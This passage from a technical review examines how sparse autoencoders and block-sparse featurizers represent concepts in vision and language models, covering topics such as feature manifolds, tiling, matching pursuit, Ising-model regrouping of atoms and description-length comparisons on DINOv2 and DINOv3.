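Hindupur and colleagues tested the first requirement with six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart, with distances from the origin alternating between 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest. But each inner cluster lies inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any half-plane that covers it also covers at least one other cluster. They scored atoms with F1, which is 1 when an atom is active on all of a cluster and nothing else. The highest F1 a half-plane can get on an inner cluster is about 2/3, and the ReLU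 and JumpReLU atoms never exceeded 0.5.

The second test used five clusters in 128 dimensions, the smallest spanning 6 dimensions and the largest 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU did better because they can use more atoms for some clusters than for others.

### An encoder based on distance

To handle both cases, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE that compares each activation with a list of prototypes $w_i$:

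$$z = \mathrm{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda \lVert a - w_1\rVert^2,\ \dots,\ -\lambda\lVert a - w_c\rVert^2\big).$$

Sparsemax finds the closest code to its input whose coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. Nearby prototypes get positive coefficients and distant ones get exactly zero, so the number of active atoms can vary. On two-dimensional data, SpaDE's best atoms had an F1 of 1 for both inner and outer clusters.

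They then trained four types of SAE on all 261 DINOv2-base tokens for each image in Imagenette, a small dataset of ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's atoms matched the classes best, with a perfect F1 score for tench (a fish), English springer, French horn and gas pump. However, each SAE had only 200 atoms for 768 dimensions, so the dictionaries were not overcomplete, and the result is little evidence of how a dictionary of 32,000 atoms would behave.

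SpaDE also suits concepts that exclude each other, as object classes mostly do, better than concepts that add up. Its coefficients sum to one, so each prototype must represent a whole combination of concepts. Ten animals in ten colours would take about 100 prototypes, while an additive dictionary could represent them with 20 atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this limit. If the animals and the colours occupy perpendicular subspaces and every colour vector has length at least $\delta$, then every prototype within $\varepsilon$ of a real combination is at least $\delta - \varepsilon$ from the animal manifold. The paper suggests using separate groups of coefficients that each sum to one, which is the code that the Minkowski hypothesis implies.

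### One atom or several

A group of atoms may isolate a concept that a single atom cannot. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that a single ReLU atom can separate a concept from the rest of the data exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap. A group of atoms that must all be active can separate the concept if its hull contains no other data, because each atom can exclude a different neighbour. On artificial data, F1 for a surrounded cluster rose from 0.405 with one ReLU atom to 0.887 with seven.

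Zhang and colleagues also used the ten Imagenette classes, with embeddings from DINOv3. In one ReLU SAE, the best single atom for tench had an F1 of 0.446, and five atoms together reached 0.768. Yet tench was the easiest class for a linear classifier to separate, so a single flat boundary would have scored much higher than 0.446, but the SAE had not learned it. Low scores for single atoms can therefore come from training as well as geometry, which makes the DINOv2 comparison harder to interpret.

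Twelve of the 15 concepts, which comprised ten image classes and five text categories, scored best overall with a single TopK atom. This fits the analysis by Hindupur and colleagues, since competition gives TopK atoms more flexible regions than ReLU atoms.

### Nested concepts

Every corgi is a dog. Suppose a network represents "dog" by a unit vector $p$ and marks corgis by adding a perpendicular unit vector $q$. A corgi's activation is then $p + q$. Separate atoms for $p$ and $q$ reconstruct it with coefficients that sum to 2, but a single atom along $p + q$ needs a coefficient of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Both an L1 penalty and a tight limit on the number of active atoms favour the single atom. The "dog" atom then stays off for corgis, a problem known as feature absorption. The same kind of merging may produce the "Elsewhere" atoms in DINOv2.

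Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, describe the geometry of such hierarchies as conditional orthogonality. Atoms at different levels of the hierarchy are exactly perpendicular, while atoms at the same level may overlap. Compared with the quasi-orthogonality of the linear representation hypothesis, this is stricter between levels and looser within them. Their SAE finds its code with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one atom at a time:

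1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every atom, and pick the atom with the largest one.
3. Add that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a chosen number of steps.

After each step of matching pursuit, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just picked, so the next atom must account for a part of the activation that this atom cannot. In the earlier example of three atoms 120 degrees apart, the activation $0.9\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2$ had a negative inner product with $d_2$, so a simple readout missed that atom. Matching pursuit first picks $d_1$ with a coefficient of 0.8, which leaves a residual of $(0, 0.173)$. The inner product of $d_2$ with this residual is $+0.15$, so the algorithm picks $d_2$ next. This reduces the squared error from 4.5% to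 1.1% of the activation's squared length, although the resulting code $(0.8, 0.15, 0)$ still differs slightly from the true code $(0.9, 0.2, 0)$.

Costa and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts, with 11 top-level concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs separated parents from children but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true concepts didn't have. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlaps between siblings, unless siblings overlapped strongly.

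On tokens from SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer, the matching-pursuit SAE had a higher $R^2$ than the other types at comparable sparsity. Costa and colleagues see this as indirect evidence of features that a single linear step cannot extract. But a better encoder should also improve reconstruction if the activations are ordinary sparse codes with no hierarchy. The result suggests that part of the error in other SAEs comes from their encoders, so their error counts slightly less against sparse coding. Showing nesting would take a more specific test, such as using WordNet's categories to check whether an atom for dogs stays active on corgis.

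The dictionaries themselves also differed. Costa and colleagues measured overlap with the Babel function,

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\ \max_{j \notin S}\ \sum_{i \in S} |D_i D_j^{\top}|,$$

which is the largest total overlap between one atom and $r$ others. Matching pursuit produced dictionaries with more overlap than the other SAEs did, but the atoms it activated together overlapped less. The coherence of a dictionary therefore depends partly on the encoder, so the high coherence of the DINOv2 dictionary may say less about the network than about the SAE. In a related test on handwritten digits, Costa, Fel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, conclude that ordinary one-step SAEs implicitly rely on nearly perpendicular atoms.

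### Sums of manifolds

For curved features, Bhalla and colleagues replace the directions of sparse coding with manifolds. In their additive mixture of manifolds, every activation is

$$a = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i,$$

where the set $S$ of active manifolds is small compared with the total number. If every $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a ray from the origin, this is sparse coding with non-negative coefficients. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a working model and don't claim that networks satisfy it. Fel and colleagues adopt the same model in *Structuring Sparsity*.

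A manifold can span more dimensions than its intrinsic dimension: a circle spans two, and the torus that Bhalla and colleagues use spans four. An SAE could encode a manifold that spans $k$ dimensions in three ways:

- Capture: a fixed group of at most $k$ atoms reconstructs every point on the manifold.
- Tiling: many atoms each cover a small patch, and they take turns as the activation moves along the manifold.
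- Dilution: several atoms are active at every point, in overlapping combinations that gradually change, and the manifold uses many more than $k$ atoms in total.

In vision networks, atoms for patch position offer possible examples of both capture and tiling. The three always-on atoms for left, right and bottom in DINOv2 resemble capture. Mannes and colleagues found atoms early in a supervised transformer that resemble tiling, since most of them covered one or two rows or columns of patches.

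### A circle worked by hand

Suppose that a feature lies on a circle of radius one, $a = \cos\theta\,u + \sin\theta\,v$, and that the SAE has $n$ atoms evenly spaced around it. If only one atom may be active, the best choice is the nearest one. With an angle $\varphi$ between that atom and the activation, the best coefficient is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The angle is equally likely to lie anywhere between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, so the average error is

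$$\frac{n}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/n}^{\pi/n} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac12 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

The error is 5.0% of the squared length with 8 atoms and 0.3% with 32, so using four times as many atoms reduces it to about a sixteenth.

If two atoms may be active, four are enough for a perfect reconstruction. They point along $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$, and the code is $|\cos\theta|$ for one axis and $|\sin\theta|$ for the other. More atoms can't lower an error of zero, but they can lower the L1 penalty. When the two atoms on either side of the activation share the work, their coefficients sum on average to

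$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}.$$

| Atoms on the circle | Active at once | Squared length unexplained | Average sum of coefficients | Cosine between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 18.2% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.273 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.974 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1.055 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 2 | 0 | 1.003 | 0.98 |

Going from 4 atoms to 8 cuts the penalty by 17% with no loss of accuracy, and going from 8 to 32 cuts it by another 5%. The coefficients must sum to at least 1, because otherwise unit-length atoms can't add up to a vector of length 1. An L1 penalty therefore favors tiling even when a small group of atoms already fits perfectly. TopK has no penalty, but it also favors tiling, because an SAE that uses one active atom for the circle instead of two can use the other for something else in the image.

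The number of atoms on the circle therefore depends on the dictionary size and the sparsity rule, and is weak evidence about the network. Tiling also puts atoms close together, as the last column shows. This is one possible source of the tight clusters in the DINOv2 dictionary, whose SAE allowed only eight active atoms per token on average.

### A condition for capture

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Suppose that a manifold spans $k$ dimensions, that some $k$ atoms span the same dimensions, and that the coherence of the whole dictionary satisfies

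$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

If the code reconstructs every point on the manifold with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, then the group of $k$ atoms alone reconstructs it with an error of order $\varepsilon$. Coherence must be low so that other atoms cannot replace the group. The limit is $1/3$ for a circle and $1/7$ for a manifold that spans four dimensions.

The theorem assumes an idealized encoder that uses orthogonal matching pursuit to compute the code after training has fixed the dictionary. This encoder picks atoms one at a time and refits all their coefficients after each pick. A trained SAE computes its code in one step and may choose other atoms. The theorem therefore describes what is possible with a given dictionary, which may differ from what the SAE does.

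Orthogonal matching pursuit also allows negative coefficients, while most SAEs don't. With non-negative coefficients, two atoms can produce only points in the wedge between them, so covering a circle around the origin takes at least three atoms in its plane. But three directions in a plane always have a coherence of at least $1/2$, above the theorem's limit of $1/3$. The four-atom solution reconstructs the circle perfectly but has a coherence of 1. So an ordinary SAE can't meet the theorem's condition even in this simple case, and the DINOv2 dictionary could still represent some curved features compactly despite its high coherence.

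### A test with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms on artificial 128-dimensional activations, at nine sparsity levels from $k = 3$ to $k = 25$. They built the activations from 48 manifolds, which came in eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and Möbius strips, with six variants of each. Each activation was the sum of points on four of the manifolds. To measure how well an SAE captured a manifold, they kept only as many atoms in the code as the number of dimensions the manifold spans, then computed how much of the manifold's contribution remained.

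Capture was best near $k = 4$ and worse at both lower and higher values. At high $k$, many redundant atoms were active at each point (dilution). Even at $k = 4$, capture can't be complete, because there is only one active atom per active manifold. The eight shapes span about 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing all four active manifolds would take around ten active atoms, even with signed coefficients. The evidence for a decline at lower $k$ comes from a single setting, $k = 3$.

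This data may be easier than a real network's. The 48 manifolds together span about 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 128 available, so the test hardly involves superposition in the sense of features needing more dimensions than the space has.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE has scattered a manifold over many atoms, a researcher can try to find the group afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They set $s_i = 1$ if atom $i$ is active and $s_i = -1$ if it isn't, and fitted

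$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j$$

to the codes. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often an atom is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two atoms after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

Capture should give mostly positive couplings within a group, tiling mostly negative ones, and dilution a mixture. Grouping atoms by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign, can therefore find both captured and tiled manifolds. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true manifolds, and decoding each group separately recovered the shape of its manifold. The groups were clearest between about $k = 8$ and $k = 16$, a range that includes the roughly ten active atoms that full capture would need.

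In tests on real activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, Bhalla and colleagues found that five types of SAE needed far more atoms for a manifold than it has dimensions, so they place current SAEs in the dilution regime. Couplings separated the atoms for colours, days and temperatures well, and so did a simpler measure of how often one atom is active when another is. Cosines between atoms did not, which makes sense because atoms that span a plane can be perpendicular.

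One could use the same method to look for hidden groups in the DINOv2 dictionary, where Fel and colleagues saw no clear blocks in the raw co-activation matrix. The dictionary's 32,000 atoms have about 512 million pairwise couplings, so the search would probably have to start with a subset.

### Tiling at the expense of rare features

Atoms that tile a common manifold are not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of activations, and $n_i$ atoms reduce its loss to $L_i(n_i)$. An SAE with $N$ atoms then minimizes

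$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N .$$

If every feature is a single direction, one atom is enough for each, and the SAE learns the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the number of atoms grows. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more atom must bring the same improvement for every feature, which gives $n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$. The result depends on which exponent is larger:

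- If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$.
- If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many atoms find only five times as many features.

A single manifold can be enough to make an SAE find far fewer features than it has atoms. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

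Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on hollow spheres of various dimensions, where every point has the same length. As they added atoms, the loss fell slowly, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for six to eight dimensions, and hadn't levelled off at 10,000 atoms. When they let the length vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension. This matches the four-atom solution for the circle, which uses one atom for each direction of each axis. They consider varying length more realistic and call this result probably the strongest argument against the danger.

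The argument may not apply to every SAE. When lengths vary, tiling would still lower the L1 penalty, so the obstacle is probably the encoder. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.45 from the origin cuts off an arc of about 52 degrees from a circle of radius 0.5, but about 154 degrees from a circle of radius 2. A ReLU atom therefore can't cover the same narrow range of directions at every length. JumpReLU has the same limitation and gave the same result. In a TopK SAE, which atoms fire depends only on the input's direction, so it might still tile. BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold after training, so it may behave more like ReLU. The experiment is worth repeating with TopK and BatchTopK, since many vision dictionaries use them.

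The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. In SAEs for a language model, Michaud and colleagues found that the frequency of atoms scaled as their rank raised to a power between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, and they took this to mean an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the power in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which is on the harmless side. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, which would be on the harmful side if $\beta$ is as low as 0.05.

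One piece of evidence for tiling in vision comes from an SAE with 7,680 atoms trained on a layer of InceptionV1. A meaningful fraction of its atoms had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, as would be expected if they tiled a manifold. Duplicate atoms could also explain this, because the L1 penalty is the same whether one atom carries a coefficient or two identical atoms share it. Duplicates would be active on the same images, while atoms that tile a manifold should respond to slightly different ones, such as curves at adjacent orientations.

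### Whether a scattered manifold is still there

Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs against some of their critics, arguing that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its code must preserve their geometry, and the only problem is that the geometry is scattered over many atoms. In Llama, SAEs of different types had different atoms, but their codes agreed closely on points from the same manifold. This would help explain why retraining gives different atoms. For example, the four-atom cross fits the circle equally well when rotated by any angle. It would also explain why steering with one atom often works badly, since adding more of it moves the activation in a straight line off the curve.

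The defence is sound when the reconstruction is nearly exact, but a curve can be lost at an error that most researchers would accept. Suppose eight atoms are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and only one can be active at a time. Every reconstruction is then a multiple of a single atom, so the circle becomes eight separate dashes pointing outwards, each running from 0.92 to 1 from the centre. The error is only 5%, but a point 10 degrees to the left of an atom gets exactly the same code as a point 10 degrees to the right. Regrouping the atoms would recover their order around the circle, but not the position of a point within each arc. If two neighbouring atoms can be active at once, the code keeps the whole circle.

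Preserving geometry is also a weak test of an SAE, because the original activations already preserve it perfectly. People train SAEs to separate an activation into parts they can study one at a time. If an SAE scatters a manifold across many atoms, they cannot do this unless they can reliably regroup those atoms without labels. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround, and say that atoms which respond to several things make it unreliable. Regrouping also cannot recover rare features that the SAE never learned because it used its atoms to tile a common one.

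## Sparse sums of subspaces: block-sparse models

Researchers can fix groups of atoms before training instead of regrouping scattered atoms afterwards, which may be unreliable. Fel and colleagues did this in *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026). Their block-sparse featurizer (BSF) still describes each activation with a few units from a large dictionary, but each unit is a block of atoms that switch on together and span a small subspace. On artificial data, BSFs recover curved features much better than SAEs do. They also describe DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than SAEs with the same number of active units, although this comparison favours blocks. Other researchers have found that one concept is often still spread over several blocks.

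### From directions to blocks

In a block-sparse model, an activation is

$$a = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g ,$$

where $S$ is a small set of the $G$ blocks, the $b$ rows of $D_g$ are the atoms of block $g$, and $z_g$ is a list of $b$ coefficients. With $b = 1$ this is ordinary sparse coding. With $b = 2$, a block can place its contribution anywhere in a plane, so one block can hold a whole circle of line orientations. The length of $z_g$ then measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction gives the orientation.

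Fel and colleagues trace the idea to two older methods. Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis (2000) learns groups of filters from natural images and sums the squared responses within each group. This sum hardly changes when an edge shifts slightly, much like the response of complex cells in the visual cortex. A BSF also keeps the position within the subspace, which independent subspace analysis discards. Yuan and Lin's group lasso (2006) is a regression method for grouped variables. It penalizes the sum of the lengths $\lVert z_g \rVert$, so whole groups enter or leave the model together.

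The model of the data is the additive mixture of manifolds from Bhalla and colleagues, with the extra assumption that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of only a few dimensions. This assumption rules out curves that wind through many dimensions.

### Why the penalty counts blocks

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from a simple story about how activations arise. Each block is off with probability $1-\pi$. If it is on, its coefficients are equally likely to be anywhere in a $b$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ and volume $V$. Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each dimension is then added to the sum. The most probable code for an activation follows in three steps:

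1. A code with $m$ active blocks has prior density $(1-\pi)^{G-m}\,(\pi/V)^m$. Each extra active block multiplies this by $\pi / \big((1-\pi)V\big)$.
2. Given the code, the density of the activation is proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\lVert a - zD\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$.
3. The most probable code maximizes the product of the two. Taking the negative logarithm, dropping constants and multiplying by $\sigma^2$ leaves

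$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 \lVert a - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda m, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \log\!\Big(\frac{(1-\pi)\,V}{\pi}\Big).$$

The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, but not on the coefficients inside them. If $R$ is greater than about one, a larger block has to reduce the error more to be worth activating, because $V$ grows as $R^b$.

The derivation determines the form of the penalty but not its size, because it compares the probability that a block is exactly zero with a density, whose value depends on the units of $z$. It also assumes the block structure. With $b = 1$, the same steps give the usual penalty on the number of active atoms, so the derivation provides a way to look for blocks but is not evidence that they exist.

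### Three versions and signed codes

Finding the best code exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations:

- The vanilla BSF learns its encoder and dictionary separately. It computes coefficients for all blocks with one linear map and keeps the $k$ blocks with the longest coefficient vectors.
- The Grassmannian BSF uses the same weights to encode and decode, apart from one learned scale factor. The atoms within a block are perpendicular and have length one.
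- The group lasso BSF multiplies each $z_g$ by $\max(1 - \theta/\lVert z_g\rVert,\ 0)$, where $\theta$ is a learned threshold. With $\theta = 2$, a vector of length 5 shrinks to length 3 and a vector of length 1 becomes zero. Training adds the group lasso penalty, and the number of active blocks can vary.

None of the three has a ReLU, so coefficients can be negative. If they couldn't, a block of two or three perpendicular atoms could represent only part of a circle or sphere centred on zero. Blocks are selected by length, which stays the same when the atoms within a subspace and their coefficients are rotated together. The reconstruction stays the same too, so the choice of blocks doesn't depend on an arbitrary set of axes.

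### A test with known factors

Fel and colleagues first tested BSFs on artificial 128-dimensional activations built from 128 factors. Half the factors were line segments, and half were curved or flat shapes such as circles, discs, spheres and helices. Each activation was the sum of points on four factors, without noise. The factors' dimensions add up to nearly 240, more than the 128 available, so the factors have to share directions, unlike the 48 manifolds in the test by Bhalla and colleagues.

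For each factor, they found the block that best predicted when the factor was present and measured how much of the factor's contribution that block alone reconstructed. For the SAE, they used as many atoms as the factor has dimensions. They also tested two other methods with multidimensional units. SMixAE, by Francel (2026), passes activations through a set of small autoencoders and keeps the most active ones. A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) divides the activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation.

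| Method | Mean $R^2$ per factor | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 | |
| The three BSFs | 0.93–0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repaired SMixAE allows negative coefficients and selects units by length separately for each activation, as the vanilla BSF does. The TopK SAE is the vanilla BSF with $b = 1$, so it also has signed codes, and its low score comes from using single directions as units.

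The test suits BSFs because the data match the method's assumptions. Every factor lies in at most three dimensions, all factors are equally common and equally strong, and they occur independently. Fel and colleagues also report each method at its best settings. For the vanilla BSF, these included $k = 4$, the true number of active factors, which is unknown for a real network.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test on similar data, with a Grassmannian BSF of 256 three-dimensional blocks. The BSF's mean $R^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's atoms after training by when they fired raised its $R^2$ to 0.65, closing about 70% of the gap. When some factors tended to occur together, the grouped SAE fell to 0.59 while the BSF stayed at 0.77. Fixing the groups in advance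 is therefore better on this data, but grouping atoms after training can recover much of what the SAE appears to lose.

Jerpelea and Ananthram also found that some factors still split, nearly always across two blocks. This happened with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, so having too many or too few doesn't explain it. Splitting got worse as $k$ rose above the true value, and at $k = 8$ every factor split. Unlike in tiling, the two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the factor, and the researchers don't fully understand why. Every factor fit in one block in at least one of ten training runs, so blocks have enough capacity and the problem lies in training.

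Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen. On the data with correlated factors, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

### A union of subspaces or a sum

MFA does badly on this data because it assumes that each activation belongs to one region. As Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Directions to Regions*, the model first picks a region $i$ and then generates

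$$a = \mu_i + W_i z + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the region's centre and the columns of $W_i$ are its directions of variation. To reconstruct an activation, it averages the regions' separate reconstructions, weighting each by the probability that the activation came from that region.

The horizontal and vertical axes of a plane are two one-dimensional subspaces. Their union is a cross, while their sum is the whole plane. The point $(3, 2)$ is the sum of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A mixture centred on zero with one region per axis can return $(3, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ or a weighted average such as $(1.5, 1)$, but never $(3, 2)$, because the weights represent uncertainty about *which* subspace the activation came from, and $(3, 2)$ contains both components at full strength.

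A mixture could still represent sums with a separate region for each combination, but this is impractical because there are about 10.7 million ways to choose four of 128 factors. The repaired version of MFA in the table keeps the subspaces that MFA learned, picks the few that best fit an activation, and fits their contributions jointly as a sum. Its score of 0.88 shows that MFA had found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way for this data.

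MFA may still work well on real networks, whose activations may not be sums of this kind. Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with up to 32,000 regions, each with ten dimensions, on two language models. In most settings, steering towards the centre of a region worked better than steering with SAE atoms. They did not test vision models.

Low-dimensional subspaces can also be built into a network. CRATE, a transformer introduced in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), assumes that tokens lie near a union of such subspaces. In each layer, an attention step compresses the tokens towards the subspaces, then one step of a sparse-coding algorithm encodes them with a learned dictionary. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that every layer lowers CRATE's measures of compression and sparsity. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic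 White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues trained CRATE on image labels and used its attention maps to outline objects. The maps scored 23.9 and 23.6 for two model sizes, compared with 14.1 and 19.2 for ordinary transformers trained on labels and about 27 for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. A network designed around subspaces can therefore learn useful representations, but this isn't evidence that DINOv2 or DINOv3, which weren't designed that way, also use subspaces.

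### Counting the bits

For real activations there are no known factors to recover, and $R^2$ alone can't rank the methods. The description length that Fel and colleagues use instead is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation with a given error. They set the error at 20% of the variance, about what classification and segmentation tolerated in the quantization test. The total has four terms:

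$$L = \underbrace{\log_2 \tbinom{G}{k}}_{\text{which blocks}} + \underbrace{L(z)}_{\text{coefficients}} + \underbrace{L(r)}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N} L(D)}_{\text{dictionary}} .$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. The second is the number needed to encode their coefficients. A coefficient with variance $v$ takes $\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + v/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the allowed error, so a coefficient whose variance is 15 times the allowed error takes two bits. The third term applies the same formula to whatever the blocks leave unexplained. The fourth is the number of bits needed to encode the dictionary, divided by the $N$ tokens that use it. For 8,000 blocks of four atoms in 768 dimensions and 100 million tokens, this is about three bits per token.

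Blocks can save many bits on the first term. Specifying 8 of 8,000 blocks takes about 88 bits. If each block has four atoms, this switches on 32 of 32,000 atoms, which would take about 361 bits to specify separately. The saving is this large only if an SAE needs all 32 atoms to reach the same error. It may need fewer, because it can switch on each atom individually. With 16 atoms, specifying them takes about 195 bits, and there are half as many coefficients to transmit.

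Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3's final-layer patch tokens, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 of them active, and block sizes from 1 to 32. For the Grassmannian version, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions at every dictionary size and sparsity level. The best block size fell slightly as the number of blocks grew.

However, these comparisons do not test the saving on the first term. They keep $G$ and $k$ fixed while $b$ changes, so the SAE has as many atoms as the BSF has blocks, and the first term is the same for both. The BSF does better because its larger units leave a smaller residual. An SAE could also reduce its residual by activating more atoms, but this would increase the first term. A test of which method describes DINOv3 more compactly would compare the best SAE with the best BSF, each chosen from all sizes and sparsities.

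The choice of BSF version also matters. With $b = 1$, the Grassmannian BSF is an SAE that must use the same weights to encode and decode, which makes it a weak baseline. The vanilla BSF doesn't have this constraint, and its best block size was between one and three, so in some settings single directions did at least as well as blocks. Fel and colleagues note that the minima are shallow and treat only the general preference for moderate blocks as reliable.

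### How many dimensions a concept has

A BSF with large blocks might show how many dimensions each concept needs. Fel and colleagues measured this with the stable rank of a block's codes, which is their total variance divided by the variance in the strongest direction. The stable rank averaged about three in DINOv3, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions, and suggest this may be because images are projections of a three-dimensional world.

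A block with a stable rank of three can still use more than three dimensions. If the variances in its 16 directions were proportional to $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac1{16}$, its stable rank would be 3.4, although every direction carries some variance. The effective rank, which takes the whole spread of variances into account, would be 10.6 for the same block. Fel and colleagues report an effective rank of roughly 60% to 66% of the available 16 dimensions, or about ten, for the vanilla and Grassmannian versions. Both measurements therefore fit a gradual decline like this one, with no clear cut-off after the third dimension. Only the group lasso version, whose penalty favours using few directions, had a low effective rank, of about 2.7.

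A block can also hold more than one concept. Training minimizes error, and unused dimensions don't reduce it, so a block with spare dimensions may take on other features. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw blocks that combined up to three separate linear features. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*) found that, on other artificial data, blocks matched to one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1. The number of dimensions a block uses is therefore poor evidence of how many a concept has, unless the same BSF's blocks use few dimensions on data where every feature is a single direction.

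The average may also depend on the network. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a mean stable rank of about 5.3 for 16-dimensional blocks in MolmoAct2, a model that controls robots from images and instructions.

Even if the typical concept had three dimensions, it would not have to be curved. A block is a flat subspace, and a ring, a filled disc and a triangle of three archetypes all fit in the same two-dimensional block. The description-length formula treats the codes as Gaussian, so a ring's empty centre does not reduce the calculated length. A good fit with blocks is therefore compatible with curved manifolds, ordinary features that tend to occur together, and the convex regions of the Minkowski hypothesis. A BSF gives researchers a small set of coordinates in which to look for the shape, but a ring may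 still be hard to recognize if the feature's strength varies, because weaker examples would fill in the centre.

### Detecting classes and mapping images

Fel and colleagues also checked whether blocks correspond to recognizable things. For each ImageNet class, they looked for the single block or atom that best detected it. Blocks had higher F1 scores than atoms at every sparsity level, and the advantage grew with block size.

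Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block's subspace. An atom has only one direction, so there was nothing to fit. A four-dimensional block thus gets a small trained classifier for each class, and larger blocks get larger ones. A fairer comparison would fit a classifier to four SAE atoms that often fire together. The result still shows that information about a class is easy to read from one block, which is useful in practice.

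The maps of where blocks fire were also smoother than those for atoms. Fel and colleagues measured smoothness by adding up the differences in activity between neighbouring patches for the eight strongest units in each image. With 64 active units, maps for four-dimensional blocks were about five times smoother than those for single atoms.

One would expect this if blocks hold whole features. As a feature varies across an animal's body, an SAE switches from one atom to the next, while a single block stays active. But pooling several atoms could smooth a map even if the atoms are barely related, and 64 blocks of four use 256 coefficients, while the SAE uses 64. Pooling an SAE's atoms in random groups of four would show how much of the effect comes from pooling.

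### Whether blocks hold whole concepts in real networks

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained BSFs with three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3 and CLIP. In rendered images they found blocks devoted to colour, position, orientation, frequency and shape. But when they removed blocks to see what the networks lost, most features turned out to be split among several blocks.

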